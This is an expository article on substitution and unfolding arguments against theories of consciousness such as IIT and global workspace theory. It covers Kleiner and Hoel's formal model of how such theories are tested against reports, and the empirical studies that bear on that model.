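# Substitution Arguments and the Falsification of Theories of Consciousness

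## How are theories of consciousness tested?

Substitution arguments concern whether experiments can test a theory of consciousness. They start from the fact that two systems can behave in the same way while working very differently inside. A theory based on internal workings may then imply that the two systems have different experiences, although an experimenter who goes by their behaviour has no reason to think their experiences differ. *Falsification and consciousness* (Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel, 2021) gave the argument its general form.

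Consciousness in this debate means subjective experience, or what it is like for someone to see a colour or feel a pain. A theory of consciousness uses facts about a physical system, usually a brain, to predict something about its experience. Modest theories predict only whether a person consciously sees an image an experimenter shows them. More ambitious theories predict how conscious a system is and what it is conscious of. With such a theory, a researcher could work out from a recording of someone's brain activity that the person is seeing a cat.

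### The theories in dispute

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from features that its proponents find in every experience, such as unity, and derives from them what a physical system must be like to have experiences. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much of a system's internal cause-and-effect structure would disappear if the system were cut in two at its weakest link (Tononi and Koch, 2014, *Consciousness*). According to IIT, a system with a Φ of zero has no experience, and a system with a higher Φ has more.

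According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at the same time without consciousness. A piece of information becomes conscious when a network of long-range connections amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain, which makes it available for speech, memory and decision-making. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) describe the neural version of the theory in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. In this version, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large part, and the sudden spread of activity is called ignition.

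According to higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. On this view, seeing red consciously requires one state that represents red and another that represents oneself as seeing red.

According to recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed, signals from the eye first sweep forward through the visual areas of the brain, and this sweep is unconscious. Experience begins with feedback, when signals from higher areas travel back and interact with activity in the lower ones.

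The relevant form of behaviourism equates consciousness with report or behaviour. A 2026 overview, *Illuminating consciousness*, connects behaviourism's long dominance in psychology with the weakness of introspection, since early psychologists had no tools for observing or reproducing another person's inner perceptions. Its influence declined from the late 1950s. *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception* recounts that, in the same decades, neuropsychologists found patients who could respond correctly to things they did not consciously see, which makes it harder to infer experience directly from behaviour.

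### Reports and what stands in for them

No instrument measures experience directly. A scanner measures blood flow and an electrode measures voltage, but neither result identifies the experience. Theories of consciousness disagree about which pattern of brain activity indicates consciousness. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) takes as a premise that researchers cannot use brain activity as an indicator from the outset, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to find out. Experimenters therefore have to infer the experience from something else, most often the subject's reports.

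Binocular rivalry is a standard example. The experimenter shows a red horizontal grating to a person's left eye and a green vertical one to the right. The person sees one grating at a time rather than a mixture, and the two alternate every few seconds although the images stay the same. The person presses a button at each switch, and the experimenter looks for brain activity that changes along with the button presses. In visual masking, another common method, a second image follows the first so quickly that the first can become invisible. The experimenter compares brain activity between trials in which people see the first image and trials in which they miss it.

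Tononi and Koch call the ability to report one's experiences the gold standard for detecting consciousness in the laboratory. The report is often just a choice between "seen" and "not seen", sometimes with a confidence rating, and researchers have trained monkeys to give similar reports. This standard is imperfect because behavior and experience don't always match. People walk and talk in their sleep, though it is doubtful that they experience anything then. Dreamers are vividly conscious but lie still and say nothing, and infants cannot report their experiences at all.

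Reporting also affects the brain data. To report an image by pressing a button, a person has to attend to it, judge it and prepare a movement, all of which produce brain activity. The review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* treats this as a confound, because some of the activity that distinguishes seen from unseen images may come from the report rather than the experience.

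Researchers have therefore developed no-report methods. *The No-Report Paradigm* (Duman, Ehmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses a 2014 experiment in which Frässle and colleagues showed each eye a pattern moving in a different direction. The eyes slowly follow whichever pattern the person currently sees and then jump back, so the experimenters could use eye movements to tell which pattern that was. They first checked the eye movements against ordinary reports and then had people watch without reporting. Brain activity linked to switches in what people saw was weaker without the reports, and it vanished in the middle frontal gyrus. Frässle and colleagues concluded that this frontal activity had to do with monitoring and reporting the switch.

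Duman and colleagues are unconvinced. They argue that a person with nothing to do starts to daydream and that the same frontal region plays a role in inward thought, so the missing activity could mean that the viewer's mind had wandered. The philosopher Ned Block raised a related worry, called the "bored monkey" problem, that a subject who has no report to make may reflect on the experience anyway. Later designs address some of these concerns. Hesse and Tsao gave macaques a small cross to follow, which moved differently in the image shown to each eye. The researchers could tell from the animals' gaze which image they saw, while the task kept the animals occupied.

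More important for the substitution argument, no-report methods still depend on earlier reports. Participants do not press a button during the trial, but researchers count their eye movements as evidence because such movements previously agreed with reports made by button press.

In other experiments, the experimenter assumes the report instead of asking for it. For example, experimenters assume that a healthy, attentive adult looking at a red square in good light sees a red square. With animals and machines, experimenters have to rely on behaviour or output instead of speech. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests planned for monkeys and mice. Kleiner and Hoel therefore use the word "report" broadly, as their argument requires, for speech, button presses and any other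 output or behaviour from which an experimenter infers an experience.

### Comparing prediction with inference

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning it must rule out some observation that could in principle occur. Successful predictions never prove such a theory, since the next one may fail. A failed prediction counts against the theory and, in the simplest version of Popper's view, refutes it.

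Brain data alone cannot show that a theory of consciousness has made a false prediction. If a theory predicts from a brain scan that a person is seeing a cat, nobody can tell without other information whether the person was in fact seeing a dog. Experimenters therefore compare the prediction with an inference about the person's experience, drawn from a report or a substitute for one. The theory survives the test if the two agree, and it is wrong if they disagree, provided the experimenter trusts the inference. Hoel (2025) notes in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that people sometimes call agreement experimental confirmation, but he thinks this language is often inappropriate.

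In the largest recent test of this kind, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and one and a half seconds. Proponents of global workspace theory and IIT had agreed in advance on what would count as a pass or a failure. Participants watched for a few rare targets and did not have to report the other images, which were visible enough that the researchers could assume people saw them. Supporters of global workspace theory expected a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it went away. None of the 655 electrodes in that region recorded both bursts. Supporters of IIT expected areas at the back of the brain to stay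 synchronised for as long as the image lasted, and the data did not show this either.

The experiment refuted neither theory. Ferrante and colleagues point out that the mathematical core of each theory is hard to test directly, and that their experiment tested proposals about where and how the brain implements it. A theorist can give up the proposal about the brain and keep the core. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) add that rival theories often make the same prediction, in which case a failed prediction counts against all of them and a successful one favours none. Better experiments might ease both problems. Substitution arguments raise a different problem, which comes from the comparison between prediction and inference itself and would remain even if the measurements were perfect.

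### From unfolding to substitution

The argument draws on claims by defenders of IIT. In a feed-forward network, signals travel in one direction, from input to output, while in a recurrent network some of them loop back. According to IIT, every purely feed-forward network has a Φ of zero. Yet Tononi and Koch observed in 2014 that for any neural network with feedback, there is a feed-forward one that gives approximately the same outputs for the same inputs, at least for computations of limited length. The feed-forward version usually needs many more units. If someone built one that matched a human brain, it would be what Tononi and Koch called a "perfect" zombie, which behaves like a person but, according to IIT, experiences nothing.

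Tononi and Koch took this as a reason to distrust behaviour when judging machines and to examine the circuitry instead, not as a problem for their theory. They proposed testing IIT first where we are confident about consciousness, for instance by checking whether Φ collapses in a person under anaesthesia. Once the theory had done well in familiar cases, it could be extended to strange ones, as happens in much of science.

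In 2019, Doerig and colleagues published the unfolding argument against what they call causal-structure theories, such as integrated information theory (IIT) and recurrent processing theory. These theories hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, beyond its inputs and outputs. Doerig and colleagues start from the premise that science must study consciousness through measurements that rest on subjective reports, and cannot assume in advance that brain activity is a sign of consciousness. Any recurrent system can be "unfolded" into a feed-forward system with the same inputs and outputs. Reports are outputs, so every experiment that relies on them gives the same result for both systems. Yet a causal-structure theory implies that the recurrent system is conscious and the unfolded one is not. If its defenders accept that the unfolded system is also conscious,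 the theory is false. If they insist that it is unconscious, their only ground is the theory itself, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that such a theory is outside science.

This bears on the plan to start with familiar cases and extrapolate. Findings from sleep and anaesthesia in humans may well fit IIT, but a feed-forward system that behaved like a human would give the same reports in the same experiments, and its Φ would be zero throughout. Much of the debate since has been about whether that possible system should count as evidence against the theory. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) records practical, methodological and philosophical objections to the argument's premises, though the debate has mostly been about IIT.

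Doerig and colleagues thought that global workspace theory and higher-order theory were safe from the unfolding argument, because they read them as theories about what a system does and not about how it is wired. Kleiner and Hoel argued that the problem affects any theory that predicts experience from internal measurements, and they blamed the way the field tests its theories rather than IIT. They treated unfolding as one example of a substitution, in which one system replaces another, the reports stay the same, and the theory's prediction changes to one incompatible with the first. Replacing a brain with a suitably programmed computer could be another example. They formally defined each step in a test and derived a dilemma. If a system's internal workings can vary while its reports stay the same, then some possible system already refutes the theory before anyone runs an experiment. If the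 reports strictly fix the internal data from which the theory makes its predictions, then no experiment can test the theory.

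## How does the formal model describe a test?

The dilemma depends on a mathematical model of how someone tests a theory of consciousness. Kleiner and Hoel build the model from three sets and three maps. One set contains the physical systems an experimenter could have tested, another contains the data that measuring them could produce, and the third contains the experiences that the theory distinguishes. One map leads from systems to data, and the other two lead from data to experiences.

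For example, an experimenter might flash a word on a screen and almost immediately cover it with a mask. The participant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether they saw the word. A recording of the participant's brain shows whether ignition occurred, the sudden spread of activity described by global workspace theory. According to the theory being tested, the participant sees the word if and only if there is ignition.

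*Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) reports a real experiment of this kind, with digits instead of words. Each digit appeared for 16 milliseconds, and a mask of letters followed 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset. Participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than five, then moved a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". Most of the change from "not seen" to "seen" happened as the delay increased from 33 to 66 milliseconds. The masked-word example reduces this to one yes-or-no answer and one yes-or-no brain measurement.

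### From systems to data

The set P contains every physical system that could in principle have been the object of the experiment. Each member, p, is a system in a particular state or going through a particular course of activity. For IIT, p might be a network of neurons or logic gates at one moment. For global workspace theory, it might be the activity in the brain's long-range connections. In the example, one p is one participant's brain during one trial. P also includes systems that nobody tests, which matters when the argument replaces one system with another.

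Measuring a system in P produces a dataset, o, and O is the set of all datasets that such measurements can produce. The map obs from P to O represents the whole experimental procedure, including the choice of instrument, the conditions of the experiment and anything the experimenter does to the system, such as the interventions that IIT requires. The argument requires only that this map exists, even though nobody could write it down in full for a real brain scan.

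The map obs is a correspondence, which may give several outputs for one input, whereas an ordinary function gives exactly one. A brain in the same state yields different data in a scanner than under electrodes. Even with a single instrument, the results vary because measurements are noisy and the system itself may behave partly at random. So obs(p) is the set of all datasets that p could yield. The set has no probabilities attached, so it doesn't distinguish unlikely datasets from typical ones.

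Kleiner and Hoel assume that the physical system alone determines the data, including the reports, so experience is not an input to obs. They think consciousness differs in this way from a quantity such as temperature.

### From data to experiences

Every theory has its own experience space, E, the set of experiences it distinguishes. In the masked word example, E has two members, "seen" and "not seen". The space in early versions of IIT described levels of consciousness, and later versions added the content of an experience.

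The map pred, from O to E, represents the theory's predictions. It is also a correspondence, because the data may only narrow down what the person is experiencing. Suppose a theory can predict from brain activity that someone is seeing an animal, but not which animal. Then pred(o) contains "cat", "dog" and every other animal, and the prediction is right if the person sees any of them. The larger this set is, the harder the prediction is to falsify, and a theory that always predicted the whole of E could never be wrong. Kleiner and Hoel acknowledge that some current theories are too vague to yield even a set of this kind, and say that their model may describe a more advanced form of such theories.

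The map inf, also from O to E, represents the experimenter's inference. In the example, inf gives "seen" when a participant answers "yes" and "not seen" when the participant answers "no". Unlike the other two maps, inf is an ordinary function, so it assigns one experience to each dataset.

This assumption is only a convenience, because the model can also represent vague reports, which are common. If a participant's answer leaves open whether they saw a cat or a dog, Kleiner and Hoel construct a new experience space in which "cat or dog" is a single element, which inf picks out. A prediction agrees with the report if the two have at least one experience in common, so "dog or horse" would agree and "horse or cow" would not.

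Critics such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson have objected that IIT gives a high Φ to fairly simple, grid-like networks. This objection contains a prediction but no inference, and Kleiner and Hoel answer that a strange prediction is not evidence against a theory until someone compares it with an inference. Hoel is more accommodating in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, where he allows that rating a very simple system as more conscious than a human being could be a problem for a theory, but only given the inference that simple behaviour is evidence against so much consciousness. He wants critics to state that inference openly.

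### When prediction and inference disagree

Both maps start from the same dataset but usually draw on different parts of it. The theory uses the prediction data, o_i (i for "internal"). The experimenter infers the experience from the inference data, o_r (r for "report"). In the example, o_i is the presence or absence of ignition and o_r is the answer "yes" or "no".

Kleiner and Hoel can now define a failed test. There is a falsification at o if

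inf(o) ∉ pred(o),

which means that the inferred experience is not among the experiences the theory allows for that dataset. If either map gives no result, for instance because the participant never answered, the dataset cannot count against the theory.

The masked-word experiment has two possible reports and two possible brain measurements, which makes four possible datasets.

| Report (o_r) | Brain activity (o_i) | Inferred experience | Predicted experience | Result |
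|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | ignition | seen | seen | match |
| "yes" | none | seen | not seen | **mismatch** |
| "no" | ignition | not seen | seen | **mismatch** |
| "no" | none | not seen | not seen | match |

The model defines falsification as a mismatch between the prediction and the inference, but a mismatch shows only that they cannot both be right, not which is wrong. If a participant answers "yes" without ignition, the theory may be false, or the participant may have pressed the wrong key. If the experience space contains more than two experiences, both could be wrong, as when the theory predicts a cat, the experimenter infers a dog and the person saw a horse. A match does not prove that either is right, since both may contain the same error.

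The inference is uncertain, especially in the third row of the table. Someone who answers "no" may have seen nothing, or may have had a faint impression and judged it too weak to mention. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* presents this "criterion problem" as a major reason for scepticism about unconscious vision.

Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, deliberately shifted people's criterion. Participants watched a rapid stream of textures and pressed a button whenever they noticed a square. In some blocks they lost a little money for each square they missed, and in others for each square they reported that wasn't there. On the standard measure of the criterion, where negative values mean a readiness to say "yes", they scored −0.30 in the first kind of block and 0.73 in the second.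 Their ability to tell squares from plain textures changed much less, from 2.12 to 2.39 on a separate scale. A second group was told to rate what they actually experienced on a four-step scale of awareness, and their criterion shifted by a similar amount.

The penalties may have changed what people experienced as well as what they said. Fahrenfort and colleagues think this typically doesn't happen, and they cite a poll at a consciousness conference in which about two thirds of the researchers agreed with them. The question isn't settled, though. People can also be cautious in reporting when there are no penalties. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people who said they had noticed nothing unusual could still, as a group, answer questions about an unexpected line, and the participants overall leaned towards saying "no".

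The result of a test can therefore depend on which rule the experimenter adopts for inf. In the study by Del Cul and colleagues, when the mask came 50 or 66 milliseconds after the digit, participants compared the digit with five more accurately than chance even on trials they rated as "not seen". An experimenter who relies on the ratings will infer that participants did not see those digits, and will attribute their accuracy to unconscious processing. One who treats accurate performance as the sign of experience will infer that they saw at least some of them. The two experimenters may then find mismatches with a theory in different places, even though they have the same data. For this reason, Hanson and Walker (2020) insist in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* that a claim of falsification is always relative to a fixed inference procedure.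 Otherwise, researchers could choose the inference that suits them after seeing the data.

### Predicting brain data from a report

Many experiments seem to run in the opposite direction. The researchers start from what a person experienced and ask what the theory implies about the brain. Ferrante and colleagues did this. They assumed that people saw the images, and supported this assumption with a separate experiment in which a surprise memory test confirmed that people had been conscious of the images, including those irrelevant to their task.

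In an appendix, Kleiner and Hoel show that this inverse test gives the same verdicts as the original one. For any experience e, they collect all the datasets for which the theory allows e:

pred⁻¹(e) = { o ∈ O : e ∈ pred(o) }.

In the inverse test, the experimenter infers an experience from the report, looks up the datasets that the theory permits for that experience, and checks whether the observed dataset o is one of them. The theory fails if o ∉ pred⁻¹(inf(o)). By the definition of pred⁻¹, o belongs to pred⁻¹(e) exactly when e belongs to pred(o). When e is inf(o), the condition for failure becomes inf(o) ∉ pred(o), which is the original definition of a falsification.

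In the masked word example, the mismatches fall in the same two rows of the table as before. If the answer is "yes", the experimenter infers "seen" and the theory requires ignition, so a recording without ignition is a mismatch. If the answer is "no", the experimenter infers "not seen" and the theory requires the absence of ignition, so a recording with ignition is a mismatch.

The equivalence also holds for weaker theories. Suppose that ignition is necessary for seeing the word but does not guarantee it. Then pred gives only "not seen" when there is no ignition, but allows both "seen" and "not seen" when there is. The third row of the table is no longer a mismatch, whichever way the experimenter runs the test, and only a "yes" without ignition counts against the theory. If the experimenter assumes that people see every image, the experiment can produce only the "yes" rows. It can then test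 whether ignition is necessary for experience, but it cannot reveal ignition without experience. Ferrante and colleagues similarly describe their aim as finding out whether the mechanisms proposed by the two theories are necessary for consciousness.

Researchers often sort brain recordings into "seen" and "unseen" trials according to participants' reports and then average each group. Fahrenfort and colleagues simulated what happens when participants become more cautious about reporting that they saw something. The weakest "seen" trials move into the "unseen" group, where they are among the strongest, so the average signal rises in both groups although the processing has not changed. Their brain recordings confirmed that the participants' criterion for reporting "seen" distorts such measures. An experimenter who treated the "unseen" average as a measure of unconscious processing could overestimate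 how much the brain does without consciousness.

### What the model leaves out

Hoel calls the model "extremely idealized". For example, it treats every mismatch the same, because its definition of falsification doesn't include how far off a prediction was. A theory that predicts a slightly wrong shade of red fails in the same way as one that predicts a cat when the person sees a dog, provided that E distinguishes the shades. Kleiner and Hoel do consider distances between predictions, which IIT's experience space makes possible, but they use them to weaken an assumption in a later proof.

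The model also contains no statistics. Suppose the masked-word theory is true, and a participant who saw the word presses "no" by mistake. The recording shows ignition, so by the definition there is a falsification at that dataset. Such mismatches will occur even if the theory is true, provided the experiment runs for long enough. In the data of Del Cul and colleagues, participants rated a digit as "seen" on 0.3 per cent of the trials that contained no digit, and this figure depends on a cut-off that the researchers placed a quarter of the way along the scale. They also compared average brain responses over many trials, whereas the table treats ignition as observable in a single trial. Hoel leaves open whether a theory may survive occasional mismatches. His argument from the model does not depend on the answer, because it concerns mismatches across all, or nearly all, of a theory's predictions.

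Real tests also produce results that are neither a match nor a mismatch. Ferrante and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A value of 1 means that the data favour neither. They looked for the lasting synchronisation in the gamma band, a range of fast brain rhythms, that supporters of IIT expected. In recordings from implanted electrodes, the Bayes factors in favour of its absence ranged from 1.15, which is close to no evidence, to 4.9. Their criterion for failure was also lenient, since a theory could pass a prediction by succeeding on one tested feature rather than all of them. They called for a formal framework that would account for measurement error and for how central each prediction is to its theory.

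*No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) proposes a much fuller description of a test, with twelve components. Researchers divide the possible results into categories before the experiment, including one for inconclusive data and failed measurements, and state how strong the evidence must be to assign a result to a category. They list their background assumptions separately. For example, the assumption that people saw every image goes on that list, whereas in Kleiner and Hoel's model it is part of inf.

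Chis-Ciure also has researchers record in advance what each result would count against. Kleiner and Hoel's model cannot represent this, because pred is a single map covering everything between the recording and the predicted experience. For the masked word, that includes the idea that broadcasting information makes it conscious, the claim that the brain does this through ignition, and the rule for recognising ignition in a recording. A mismatch counts against the combination. If a defender later changes the rule for recognising ignition, this gives a new pred in the model, and the mismatch with the old one remains. Chis-Ciure reaches a similar result by dating each version of a theory. A revised version is a successor, and earlier support carries over only for the parts it kept unchanged.

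## Why would independent data refute a theory in advance?

A single mismatch between prediction and inference does not show which of them is wrong. The first horn of the dilemma is a worse case. For every report an experiment could produce, some possible system gives that report and contradicts the theory. Kleiner and Hoel prove that this happens whenever prediction data and inference data are independent. They first show that replacing one system with another can force a mismatch, then that independence guarantees such a replacement for every report.

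### Replacing a system and keeping its report

The proof starts by grouping systems according to what they can report. For a report o_r, the group is

P(o_r) = { p ∈ P : o_r ∈ obs(p) }.

Here "o_r ∈ obs(p)" is shorthand for "measuring p could yield a dataset containing the report o_r". In the masked-word example, P("yes") contains everything in P that could answer "yes", whether or not it is a brain.

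Now let S be a map from P(o_r) to itself. It replaces each system in the group with a system that can give the same report. S is a substitution for o_r if, for at least one system p,

pred(obs(p)) ∩ pred(obs(S(p))) = ∅.

The expression pred(obs(p)) stands for all the experiences that the theory allows for any dataset that p could yield. The condition therefore means that no experience the theory allows for the original is also allowed for its replacement. If the theory allows "cat or dog" for the original and "dog or horse" for the replacement, the replacement is not a substitution, because both systems could be seeing a dog.

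In the masked-word example, the original could be a brain that shows ignition and answers "yes", and the replacement could be a system that answers "yes" without ignition. The theory implies that only the original sees the word.

There is a universal substitution if every report in the experiment has a substitution of its own. The definition allows a different map for each report, even though the name suggests a single replacement that works everywhere. The masked-word experiment needs one map for "yes" and one for "no".

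### Why a substitution forces a mismatch

Suppose there is a substitution for o_r, and p is a system whose prediction it changes. Pick a dataset o that p could yield and a dataset o′ that S(p) could yield, both containing the report o_r. By the definition of a substitution,

pred(o) ∩ pred(o′) = ∅.

The experimenter infers the experience from the report alone, and the report is the same in both datasets, so inf(o) = inf(o′). Since pred(o) and pred(o′) have no members in common, the inferred experience must be missing from at least one of them, and the theory is falsified for each dataset where it is missing. It is missing from both if, for example, the theory predicts a dog for one system and a horse for the other while both report a cat.

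The proof relies on inf giving a single experience. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, points out that a vague report can agree with two incompatible predictions. If a participant says only "cat or dog", and the theory predicts a cat for the original and a dog for the replacement, neither dataset contains a mismatch. Ganesh calls this a minor objection, and the enlarged experience space that Kleiner and Hoel use for vague reports answers it. In that space, the element "cat or dog" belongs to both predictions, so they overlap. The replacement then no longer counts as a substitution, and the case is not a counterexample to the proof. However, substitutions become harder to find, because the two predictions have to differ by more than the vagueness of the report.

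Kleiner and Hoel do not think one substitution refutes a theory. A defender of the ignition theory could say that a "yes" without ignition is misleading and that the system saw nothing. Theories in other sciences also include claims about cases that nobody can check. A universal substitution is harder to explain away, because it produces a mismatch for every report. If the experimenter's inference is correct in even one of these cases, the theory's prediction for that case is false. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either the theory is false or every inference is wrong, although the second option follows only if a report means the same in every system that gives it.

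### When universal substitutions exist

Two assumptions together guarantee a universal substitution. The first is that the theory is minimally informative. For any dataset o, let ō be the set of all datasets that could come from a system that could also have produced o. The theory is minimally informative if for every o there is another dataset o′ such that

pred(ō) ∩ pred(ō′) = ∅.

Kleiner and Hoel call this a "gentle" assumption and say it rules out theories that only ever make one prediction, but their formula also rules out some theories that make more than one. The weaker theory, on which ignition is necessary but not sufficient for seeing the word, makes two different predictions. Both allow "not seen", so the theory is not minimally informative.

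Measurement noise can also make the two predictions overlap, even if the theory itself is perfectly sharp. Suppose P contains one borderline brain whose recording might or might not show ignition, depending on the measurement. That brain belongs both to the systems that could have produced a recording with ignition and to those that could have produced one without it. Both sets of datasets then include both kinds of recording, so the predictions overlap. This difficulty is mostly technical, because a substitution needs only one pair of systems for each report. One can leave the borderline brain aside and look for pairs whose recordings are clear, but the general theorem doesn't supply them.

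The second assumption is independence. Prediction data and inference data are independent if, for any two pieces of prediction data o_i and o_i′ and any report o_r, there are systems p and ν(p) such that

- p can yield o_i and o_r, and
- ν(p) can yield o_i′ and o_r.

Kleiner and Hoel use ν (nu) for a map from P to P that they call a variation. It changes the internal data from o_i to o_i′ without changing the report.

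The existence proof combines the two assumptions. Choose any report o_r and a dataset o that contains it. Because the theory is minimally informative, there is a dataset o′ whose prediction is incompatible with that of o. Because the data are independent, there is a system p that can yield the internal data of o together with o_r, and a system ν(p) that can yield the internal data of o′, again together with o_r. Everything that p could yield lies in ō and everything that ν(p) could yield lies in ō′, so

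pred(obs(p)) ∩ pred(obs(ν(p))) = ∅.

Both p and ν(p) belong to P(o_r), so the map that sends p to ν(p) and leaves every other system unchanged is a substitution for o_r. Since o_r could have been any report, there is a universal substitution.

One step of the proof is not quite rigorous, because the system ν(p) can yield the internal data of o′ but may be unable to yield o′ itself, which may contain a different report. The step is valid if ō groups systems by their internal data alone. This makes the first assumption slightly stronger, and the rest of the proof still holds.

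The main theorem of the first horn is therefore that if prediction data and inference data are independent and the theory is minimally informative, then either every inference is wrong or the theory is already false.

### The masked word again

Suppose for simplicity that each system in the masked-word experiment yields exactly one dataset. If reports and recordings are independent, all four combinations are then possible. Some system answers "yes" with ignition, another answers "yes" without it, and the same holds for "no". For the theory in the earlier table, each report therefore has one mismatching case, as the theorem requires.

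The example is small enough to check every other theory based on ignition. Such a theory can allow only "seen", only "not seen", or both when ignition is present, and has the same three options when it is absent, which gives nine theories. In each case, one possible system answers "yes" and another answers "no", so a theory that never conflicts with a report must allow both experiences with and without ignition, and only the theory that rules nothing out does this. Even the theory that ignition is necessary but not sufficient for seeing fails, because one possible system answers "yes" without ignition, even though that theory was too weak for the theorem to apply.

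The same eight theories fail if we replace ignition with Φ or with feedback between visual areas, because the check doesn't use any property specific to ignition. If the internal data can accompany any report, they carry no information about the reports. A theory that predicts experience from those data will then be wrong in at least one case, as long as the experimenter trusts the reports.

Mismatches become more common as the experience space grows. With ten reports, each indicating a different experience, and ten kinds of recording, each predicting exactly one of those experiences, independence makes all hundred pairings possible, and only ten of them match. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel describes a universal substitution as one that changes all or nearly all of a theory's predictions while the inferences stay the same. The original paper's formal definition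 requires only one affected system per report, so a theory could satisfy it while being right about every other system. Full independence comes closer to Hoel's description, at least if one counts possible pairings rather than how often each would occur. He leaves open whether a "partial" substitution, which affects only some of the predictions, should count against a theory.

### How much does independence demand?

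Independence is a strong condition, since it requires every kind of internal data to be compatible with every report. This may be plausible for a theory that uses one measurement, such as the presence of ignition, but it is much less plausible for a theory that needs a full description of the system. That description might include the nerve signals that move the finger towards the "yes" key, and a system with those signals would have to be wired very oddly to press "no".

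The conflict can be complete in an artificial neural network, where the report is usually the state of the output nodes. If the theory's prediction data include the state of every node, they include the report, so no network can have the internal data of a "yes" and report "no". Kleiner and Hoel write that one can give a network arbitrary prediction data by adding nodes, changing connections and altering the hidden nodes, which are not part of the output. But this holds only for data about the hidden part of the network. Ganesh objects along these lines that some changes to the internal data may preserve the report while others change it.

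Kleiner and Hoel relax the condition in an appendix. They assume that predictions have distances between them, as they do in IIT. The nearest neighbours of a dataset o are the datasets whose predictions are incompatible with that of o but differ from it least. Weak independence requires only that the internal data of o can change into the internal data of one of these neighbours while the report in o stays the same. The variation no longer has to reach every other possible state of the system. The weaker definition also starts from a dataset that can occur, so it doesn't require every report to go with every kind of internal data.

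The existence proof still works because it needs only one incompatible prediction for each report. Suppose a theory distinguishes a thousand shades of colour. Full independence would require that a system reporting a particular red could have the internal data for any other shade, including green, whereas weak independence requires only that it could have the data for the nearest shade that the theory treats as a different experience. Weakening the requirement makes no difference in the masked-word example, because each prediction has only one alternative and all four combinations are still necessary.

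The resulting refutation is also weaker. Few people would abandon a theory because a system reports one shade of red and the theory predicts the next. If the participant just reports "red", there may be no mismatch. A prediction then conflicts with the report only if it falls outside what the word "red" covers, so a larger variation is needed.

Even weak independence is sufficient for a universal substitution, but it isn't necessary. Showing that a theory's data are not independent therefore blocks this proof but doesn't show that the theory is free of substitutions, which depends on whether each report has a suitable pair of systems.

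### Which systems could serve as substitutes?

Under the formal definition, a substitute only has to belong to P and be able to give the report in question. If P includes loudspeakers, one that plays a recorded "yes" would qualify, but no experimenter would infer from it that anything had seen a word. For the argument to be convincing, the substitute must give the experimenter the same grounds for that inference as the original did. In practice, it must behave the same way throughout the experiment and under any follow-up questions. Kleiner and Hoel therefore look for systems that reproduce the original's whole relation between inputs and outputs.

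**Neural networks.** Artificial neural networks are the best-understood case. Ganesh writes out the equations for a simple recurrent network:

h_t = σ(W_H h_{t−1} + W_I x_t)

o_t = W_T h_t

At each time step t, the state h_t of the hidden nodes depends on their previous state and the new input x_t, and the output o_t depends on h_t. The W's are tables of connection strengths, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. Another network can have a different number of hidden nodes and different connection strengths but give the same output for every input. If the theory makes its predictions from the hidden nodes, swapping one network for the other changes the prediction data but not the report. The prediction itself may stay the same, and Ganesh argues that the theorem should be restricted to variations that change it, which matters most for theories based on function.

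Two mathematical results support replacing a recurrent network with a feed-forward one, and they preserve slightly different things. One is unrolling. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) explains that it gives an exact equivalent for any recurrent network that runs for a finite time. For example, a recurrent unit can track whether it has received an odd or even number of pulses by combining each new input with its own previous state. A feed-forward version can pass each input along a chain of nodes, one for each time step it has to store, and combine the stored inputs at the end. If the chain has room for four inputs, the two versions give the same output for four steps. At the fifth step, their outputs may differ because the chain no longer holds the first input.

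*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which presents the third version of IIT, uses this method on a strongly integrated system small enough to build easily. The feed-forward copy gives the same outputs over at least four time steps, but Φ is above zero in every state of the original and zero in the copy.

The other result is the universal approximation theorem of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White. As Levelt (1990) summarises it, a feed-forward network with one hidden layer can approximate practically any function as closely as one likes, given enough hidden nodes. On a small share of the inputs, the error may exceed the chosen margin. If the report is a "yes" or "no", small errors usually make no difference, but they can flip the answer when the original was close to its threshold.

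Unfolding removes Φ, and Doerig and colleagues also describe how to add it. They start with a feed-forward network that computes some function F and cut it between two layers. At the cut they insert a recurrent device with a high Φ, which transforms the signal by a function g, followed by a feed-forward network that undoes the transformation by computing g⁻¹. If f_α is what the network computes before the cut and f_β what it computes after, the result is

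f_β ∘ g⁻¹ ∘ g ∘ f_α = f_β ∘ f_α = F.

Inserting the device leaves the output unchanged but gives the whole system the device's Φ, which can be as high as the builder likes. The device must transform the signal reversibly, and Doerig and colleagues give an example that does. They then apply the same method to the content of experience. If the inserted network has the structure that IIT associates with the smell of ham, the system can report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it is smelling ham. Nobody knows what that structure is, so this version is possible only in principle.

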